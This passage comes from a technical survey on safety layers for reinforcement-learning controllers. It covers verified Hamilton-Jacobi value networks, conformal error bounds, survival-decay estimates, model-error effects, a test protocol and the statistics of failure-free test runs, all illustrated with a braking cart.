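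Yang and colleagues identify three obstacles to scaling to larger systems. Counterexamples become rare and hard to find, retraining on them can shrink the approved set to nothing, and the proof is slow. Verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take over two hours. They therefore search for counterexamples along the set's boundary, train the network to keep states from which the system enters the set in one step, and reduce the number of linear pieces. With these changes, they obtained verified values for all nine tasks in their benchmark.

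Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, sped up the search further. Older methods follow the network's gradient to individual counterexamples and can miss whole regions. The new method trains a group of decision trees to divide the state space into boxes that probably contain violations, then draws many counterexamples from each box. The solver still does the final proof. The table gives the share of truly safe states that the verified set covered, and the total time:

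| Task (state dimensions) | Gradient search | Box search |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9%, 4 min | 97.4%, 2 min |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3%, 97 min | 94.6%, 21 min |
| Model racing car (4) | no proof in 150 min | 61.6%, 29 min |
| Cart with a pole (4) | 45.9%, 139 min | 45.0%, 33 min |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0%, 133 min | 69.9%, 29 min |

These figures are averages over three seeds, and the times for gradient search varied enormously. With box search, the solver's final proof took 3 to 70 seconds on average, so most of the time went into finding counterexamples and retraining. A state counts as "truly safe" if the fallback had no violation in 100 simulated steps from it. On the cart with a pole, the verified set leaves out more than half of the truly safe states, which would make a safety layer very restrictive. The largest system has six dimensions, which is also roughly the limit for grids,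 so it is not yet clear that verified networks scale better than grids.

A safety layer that stores only $\hat V$ needs a model at run time to predict the next state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by verifying a value $\hat Q(s,a)$ that also takes the action as input. The second condition then requires every approved action to lead to a state that also has at least one approved action. To spare the solver from searching for that action, the paper trains a separate policy network to propose one. If the proposed action is always approved, an approved action always exists.

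Their network multiplies the outputs of two branches, one of which takes only the state as input and the other both state and action. This helps in the cart example because the safety value changes at a rate of $v + va/2$, which contains the product of speed and acceleration, and ordinary small networks represent products poorly. On four tasks with three to six inputs, the verified safe sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69 on the paper's scale. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty every time. Li and colleagues report no run times. Their layer runs without a model, but the proof still requires one.

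Another option is to prove a bound on the network's error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a solver that handles nonlinear formulas, so the network isn't limited to ReLU units. They tested it on a double integrator, using a network with a single layer of 16 units. Proving that the error was at most 0.30 took 23 minutes. A bound of 0.27 took 46 minutes after retraining on a counterexample, and 0.243 took 92 minutes. Further training could not reach 0.219. The final bound is coarse, since the margin at the centre of the starting set was only 0.5. Larger networks would also be harder for the solver to check.

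All these proofs are about a model of the machine. Clement and colleagues verify the fallback on a neural network that approximates the real dynamics, and their guarantee assumes that the approximation is exact throughout the approved set. They suggest adding a margin to the second condition to account for the approximation error. Until someone measures that error on the real machine, such a proof is closer to a very thorough simulation test than to a guarantee about the machine itself.

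### Estimating the error from samples

For systems too large for a solver, engineers can sample states to correct the critic's safety boundary, its zero level. Suppose they draw thousands of states that the cart's critic approves and run the fallback from each. If the lowest value among the states that led to a crash is −0.28, the layer can approve only states below −0.28 instead of everything up to 0.

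A single bad prediction can make the corrected layer too cautious. If the agent also crashes from one unusual state with a value of −1.5, the layer requires 5.5 metres at 4 m/s, even if the critic is right everywhere else. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes this sensitivity to outliers in an earlier method and proposes allowing some failures in the sample in exchange for a weaker probabilistic guarantee.

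*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction smaller by training the network to err on the cautious side. An earlier method, DeepReach, trains a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and penalises errors in both directions equally, so about half of them make states look too safe. ConDR mainly penalises errors in the dangerous direction and aims for a margin $\epsilon$ on the cautious side. An exact solution of this modified problem never classifies a lost state as safe, and it differs from the true value by at most $\epsilon\tau$ when $\tau$ seconds are left.

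The training also needs a term that stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe. Without this term, the network did so, and the safety layer was always in control. In a simulation of two aircraft, this led to collisions in 35% of runs, compared with 18% without the layer, probably because the network's value no longer indicated which way to steer. A safety layer can therefore be dangerous even if its critic never classifies an unrecoverable state as safe.

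To estimate the remaining error, Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points and measured how much the network violated the equation at each. They sorted the violations from smallest to largest and used the 198,137th as the bound $\delta$, known as a *conformal* bound. Choosing a position slightly beyond the 99th percentile gives 99.9% confidence that the violation is at most $\delta$ for 99% of the sampling distribution. If the bound held everywhere, shifting the zero level by $\delta$ times the horizon would exclude every lost state. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor, $\delta$ was 0.158 for ConDR and 0.231 for DeepReach.

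But the missing 1% may be exactly the states near the boundary, and a policy that earns its reward there could visit them in every episode.

The closed-loop tests, which used the uncorrected boundary, give a better idea of what the layers achieve. Each figure is the share of runs with a collision:

| System (state dimensions) | No layer | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft (3) | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
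| Two aircraft (6) | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles (9) | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

A conventional solver had confirmed that every aircraft run began in a safe state, so the 2.1% failure rate is due entirely to the layer. No such check was possible for the two larger systems, and some of those runs may have begun in states where failure was unavoidable. ConDR is a clear improvement and adds almost no interventions except on the quadrotor, but these failure rates are still far too high when the hazard is a collision.

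### When every policy eventually fails

In a system with enough random noise, even the best policy fails sooner or later. The probability of staying safe forever is then zero in every state, so it can't show that one state is more dangerous than another. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, measure how quickly the chance of survival falls instead. Let $Z(t,s)$ be the probability that an agent starting in $s$ is still safe after $t$ steps of a fixed policy. For large $t$,

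$$Z(t,s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\mu^t.$$

The factor $\mu$, at most 1, is the same for all starting states and measures how safe the policy is as a whole. The function $\varphi(s)$ measures how safe each state is relative to the others, and $c$ is a constant. Here $\mu$ and $\varphi$ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that maps survival probabilities over $t$ steps to those over $t+1$.

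Suppose the cart makes one trip after another on a floor that is sometimes wet. After a trip on a dry floor, the next trip is dry with probability 0.99 and wet with 0.01. On a wet floor, the cart crashes with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the floor dries with probability 0.5 or stays wet with 0.4. The equations

$$0.99\,\varphi_{\text{dry}} + 0.01\,\varphi_{\text{wet}} = \mu\,\varphi_{\text{dry}}, \qquad 0.5\,\varphi_{\text{dry}} + 0.4\,\varphi_{\text{wet}} = \mu\,\varphi_{\text{wet}}$$

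give $\mu = 0.9984$ and $\varphi_{\text{wet}} = 0.84\,\varphi_{\text{dry}}$. The chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 19% from a dry start and 16% from a wet one. If the cart drives more slowly on wet floors and crashes there with probability 0.01 instead (the floor then stays wet with 0.49), $\mu$ rises to 0.9998 and the chance from a dry start to 83%. Both policies have a zero chance of lasting forever, but the second is obviously much better.

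The approximation requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other with some probability before it fails, and that one decay rate dominates the rest. Jang and colleagues use recorded trajectories, without a model, to learn $\mu$ and a version of $\varphi$ that also depends on the action. In simulated control tasks, their method matched modern baselines in reward and safety. They also used it on a real UR3 robot arm preparing food, where a layer picked sufficiently safe actions from several candidates.

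Long-run predictions are very sensitive to errors in $\mu$. If a network estimates $\mu$ as 0.9994 instead of 0.9984, the predicted chance of surviving 1,000 trips rises from 19% to about 55%. EigenSafe therefore seems better suited to ranking actions and policies than to certifying how long a system will last.

### What a wrong model does

At 4.1 metres and 4 m/s, a layer that assumes brakes of 2 m/s² approves the cart's state with 10 centimetres to spare. If worn brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², the cart needs $4^2/(2 \cdot 1.6) = 5$ metres. Even with full braking from 4.1 metres, it hits the wall at

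$$\sqrt{4^2 - 2 \cdot 1.6 \cdot 4.1} \approx 1.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

The layer cannot correct its mistake on the way, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

With the weaker brakes, the cart needs 5 metres to stop from 4 m/s. Adding a fixed metre to the old boundary provides that distance, but at 6 m/s the cart needs 11.25 metres instead of 9, so the buffer is 1.25 metres too short. It is better to recompute the whole recoverable set with the weakest brakes the engineer expects.

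Other errors have similar effects. In the table, the cart's sensors show 4 m/s, and the last column assumes that the layer orders full braking when they show 4.1 metres to the wall:

| Error | Example | Distance needed | Cart's speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | 1.6 instead of 2 m/s² | 5.0 m | 1.7 m/s |
| Sensor error | cart is 0.2 m closer and 0.2 m/s faster than measured | 4.6 m | 1.4 m/s |
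| Delay | brakes respond 0.2 s late | 4.8 m | 1.7 m/s |
| Moving obstacle | it comes towards the cart at 0.5 m/s | 5.0 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Unlisted hazard | a pallet stands 1.5 m in front of the wall | 5.5 m | 2.4 m/s |

If weak brakes, the sensor error and the delay occur together, the cart needs about 6.55 metres. This is slightly more than the sum of the separate allowances, because a faster cart travels further during the delay and also takes longer to stop.

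For the moving obstacle, 5 metres is enough for the cart to stop by the time the obstacle reaches it. If the obstacle keeps coming, it will still hit the stationary cart, and no braking policy can prevent that. The designer has to decide whether such a contact counts as a failure. If it does, the cart needs to be able to reverse or move out of the way.

An unlisted hazard is the hardest case because no safe distance from it can be set in advance. The constraint margin $h$ measures only the distance to the wall, so a proof that the cart never enters the hazard remains valid even if the cart destroys the pallet. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* refers to the *operational design domain*, which specifies the conditions under which a system should never have certain failures. For the cart, it could require a clear track, and a sensor that reports any object ahead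 could check this before and during each trip.

Givens and colleagues derive how much model error ConDR's margin can tolerate. If the learned value satisfies its inequality with $\epsilon$ to spare everywhere, the guarantee still holds under any error in the dynamics that changes the value's rate of change by at most $\epsilon$. For the cart, this change is the value's slope in $v$ (about 2 at 4 m/s) times the missing 0.4 m/s² of braking, so the margin would have to be about 0.8. Over the 2.5 seconds the weak brakes take to stop the cart, that margin could move the boundary outwards by up to 2 metres, although 1 metre would be enough.

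In simulation, the pursuing aircraft flew faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. With margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, collisions stayed at their original level until the speed error reached roughly 2%, 5% and 10%, respectively. With no margin, the layer failed almost as quickly as DeepReach. The approved set became less accurate roughly linearly as the margin grew. A curve of collisions against speed error is useful to a designer because it shows the model error at which protection begins to fail.

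Sensor errors may also be deliberate. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that small, bounded disturbances of agents' observations could raise the safety cost while the task reward stayed high. Monitoring the reward may therefore not reveal the problem. Tests with random noise can miss it too, because random errors partly cancel out over several readings and deliberate ones need not. A safety layer designed for the worst error within a bound handles both kinds, provided the actual errors stay within that bound. *GUARDIAN* (2026) applies this idea to systems that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, by combining bounds on the network's output with a Hamilton–Jacobi safety layer.

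### A test protocol

A test should look for failures where they are most likely, and report them so that averages can't hide them:

1. Fix the policy, the layer, the definition of a failure and the number of episodes before starting. Switch off exploration noise if the deployed agent won't use it.
2. Report the share of episodes with any violation as well as the mean cost. If 3 of 300 episodes contain a violation, the measured rate is 1%, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.
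3. Run the same starting states with the layer on, with the layer off, and with the fallback alone. Also report how often the layer intervenes.
4. Start some episodes just inside the computed boundary, at several speeds. For the cart, this could mean 1.1 metres at 2 m/s, 4.1 at 4 m/s and 9.1 at 6 m/s. Report these results separately, because a combined rate depends on how many such starts the test includes.
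5. Vary the brakes, delays, sensor errors and obstacle speeds until the system fails. If the layer's design assumes at least 1.5 m/s² of braking, tests at 1.5 should produce no crashes from approved states, and tests at 1.4 should produce some. If they don't, the starts are probably too easy.
6. Repeat the test for policies from several training seeds, and list each policy's result.

Clement and colleagues ran the comparison in step 3 in a simulated race with randomly placed obstacles, sensing errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The normal controller collided in all five runs, and the fallback alone collided in four. There were no collisions with the layer switching between them, and the layer intervened in 58% of steps on average.

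The fallback's formal proof does not rule out its four collisions. The proof covers only starts inside the verified set and assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant, which is not true near obstacles. The layer also braked when the predicted state was outside the verified set, and braking is not part of the verified fallback. The proof alone therefore can't explain the good result, and only the separate run of the fallback revealed this.

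### How much a clean test shows

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%. A clean run of 300 episodes therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other large numbers, the limit is roughly $3/n$:

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
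|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A cart that makes 1,000 trips a day with a failure rate of 1% would crash about ten times a day. To show that it crashes less than once in 100 days, an engineer would need about 300,000 trips without a crash.

Simulation can supply that many episodes. At the 621,000 steps per second that CRAX reports for PPO, 300,000 episodes of 100 steps take less than a minute. But those episodes test the simulator's brakes. If the real brakes are weaker, the result will be wrong, and running more episodes will make it more precise without correcting it.

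The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Three hundred trips with one cart on one dry afternoon provide little evidence about other carts or wet floors. Testing several policies and choosing one that passes raises the chance that it passed by luck. If ten policies each fail in 1% of episodes, the chance that at least one passes all 300 is about 40%. The chosen policy needs a fresh test, and so does any system repaired after a failure.

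Hardware tests in this field show that the methods can work outside simulation, but they are too small to establish a low failure rate. Clement and colleagues put their verified layer on a one-tenth-scale car and drove it on a track it had not seen before. The car followed its path in a run without obstacles and got past six obstacles in another. Jiang and colleagues trained SAC with a PID multiplier, using a learned safety value as the cost, then tested it in a real vehicle on slippery ground. They report that it reached its goal more often than the baselines, with smoother manoeuvres and larger safety margins. PPO-EAL's gear-assembly test was also too small, since even 20 perfect trials would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

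Simulation can't replace hardware tests. λ-Reachability's humanoid critics did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. For the cart, the imaginary wall suggested earlier for training also makes a larger hardware test practical. At one minute per trip, 300 trips take five hours, and some can start right at the boundary.
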